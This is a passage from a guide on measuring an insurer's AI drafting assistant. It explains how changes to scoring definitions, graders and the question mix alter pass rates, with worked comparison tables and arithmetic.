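*AI Evals* recommends a new round of error analysis after an incident, a surge in complaints or a significant change to the system. It describes typical cycles of two to four weeks, with at least 100 new outputs reviewed in each round and 10 to 20 a week between rounds. Each batch should include some random outputs, because a batch based only on complaints would miss faults that users don't report.

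The insurer should read drafts more often than it changes its definitions, because each change makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. It could reopen the target immediately if a gap in the criteria lets a draft with a deal-breaker pass, and save smaller changes for a quarterly version.

### Comparing scores across definitions

When a definition changes, the score can change even if the system doesn't. On CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI systems can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% after Anthropic corrected problems in the test and ran the model in less restrictive software. For example, the grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The two scores don't separate the effect of correcting the test from the effect of changing the software.

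A higher score doesn't prove that a new definition of factual accuracy is better. In *llms as judges and user preference correlation* (2025), a practitioner reports that measured factual accuracy jumped to 78% after the team changed how it compared answers with expert-validated ones. The new figure was closer to the results of user preference tests. The new definition may well be sounder, but that match is weak evidence for it, because users can prefer a wrong answer.

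To make a fair comparison, the insurer has to score the same drafts under both definitions. Suppose it reported 85% in January, then changed both the assistant and the definition, and reported 80% in April. It saved the January drafts, so it can fill in the other two figures:

| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| January drafts | 85% | 72% |
| April drafts | 90% | 80% |

The assistant improved by five points under the old definition and eight under the new one. It appears to have got five points worse in the published figures because the January score used the old definition and the April score used the new one. The insurer can't convert its other old scores by subtracting a fixed amount, because the new definition lowered the January score by 13 points and the April score by ten. How much the new definition lowers a score depends on which faults the drafts contain.

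The insurer therefore needs to keep each draft with the policyholder's message and the version of the policy that applied. It should use the same judge for all four figures, because changing the judge can also change the scores. If the old drafts are gone, the insurer should start a new line on its chart and mark the date.

A change in what people ask can also change the score. Suppose the assistant passes on 60% of storm questions and 90% of all others. If storm questions rise from 5% to 30% of messages, the overall pass rate falls from 88.5% to 81%, even though the assistant answers each kind of question as well as before. Reporting the two rates separately would show that neither had changed.
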